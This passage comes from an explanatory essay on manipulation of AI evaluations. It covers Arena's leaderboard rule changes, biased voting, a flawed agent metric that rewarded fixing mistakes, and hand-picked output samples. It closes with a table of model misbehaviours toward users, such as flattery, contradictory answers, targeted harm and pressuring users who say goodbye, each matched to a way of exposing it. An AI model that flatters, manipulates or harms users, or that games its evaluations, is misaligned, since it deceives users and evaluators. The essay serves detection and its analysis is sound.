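Arena has since changed its rules. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release. Under the April 2026 policy, companies may still test several versions privately. A company that wants a score shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules deal with lucky scores and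 switched models, but they don't stop a company from choosing the version that appeals most to voters.

Voters can also distort the scores by recognising a model's style and voting for it every time, whatever its answer. If such voters cast 5% of the votes in the contests of a model that would otherwise win half, it would win 52.5% and its score would rise by about 17 points. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026, it began filtering out votes more consistently when an answer had revealed which model wrote it.

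A dishonest vote takes more effort when annotators judge whole policies, because each voter has to read a long sample or use an account for weeks. But there are usually fewer honest votes too, so a manipulator needs fewer dishonest ones. Five dishonest judges on a panel of 100 have the same 5% share as 50,000 dishonest votes among a million. Choosing the judges protects a developer more than giving them more to read, because a small group can't then volunteer and cast a large share of the votes.

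Judging larger units also requires new measures, which can reward the wrong thing even when nobody is trying to cheat. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents based on events in whole working sessions, such as retries and signs of disapproval. One measure was whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and an agent that got everything right earned none. In September Arena changed the measure to count getting things right the first time.

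A developer who shows people collections of outputs can manipulate the result more directly, by choosing the collection. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad. A random sample of fifty would contain no bad answers only 0.5% of the time, but a developer who generates 1,000 answers can pick fifty good ones. The developer could also draw random samples until one had no bad answers, which would take about 194 attempts on average, and truthfully say that the published sample was random. To prevent this, someone else should draw the sample, and only once, after the developer has finalized the model.

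### Which judgment exposes which manipulation

| Manipulation | What exposes it best | What this can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in most answers | A set of the model's answers, read by someone other than the user | Flattery that is rare, or that readers never notice |
| Opposite answers to different users | Replies to matched prompts, side by side | Topics that nobody thought to test |
| Harm aimed at a few users | Replies to users who differ in only one trait | Traits that nobody thought to vary |
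| Pressure on users who say goodbye | The single reply, judged by an outsider | Slow escalation over many conversations |
| Advice that sounds good but turns out badly | One conversation, rated after the outcome | Outcomes that are distant or hard to check |
| Changing what users want | A randomised trial that asks about their wishes before and after | Which wishes should count |
| Publishing a lucky score | New votes on the released model | A version that truly suits voters' weaknesses |
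| Hand-picked examples | One random sample, drawn by an outsider | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Organised voting | Judges whom the organiser selects | Biases that the selected judges share |

Return visits aren't the best test for anything in the table, because people who fall for a manipulation may well keep coming back. They are more useful for detecting changes that put people off.
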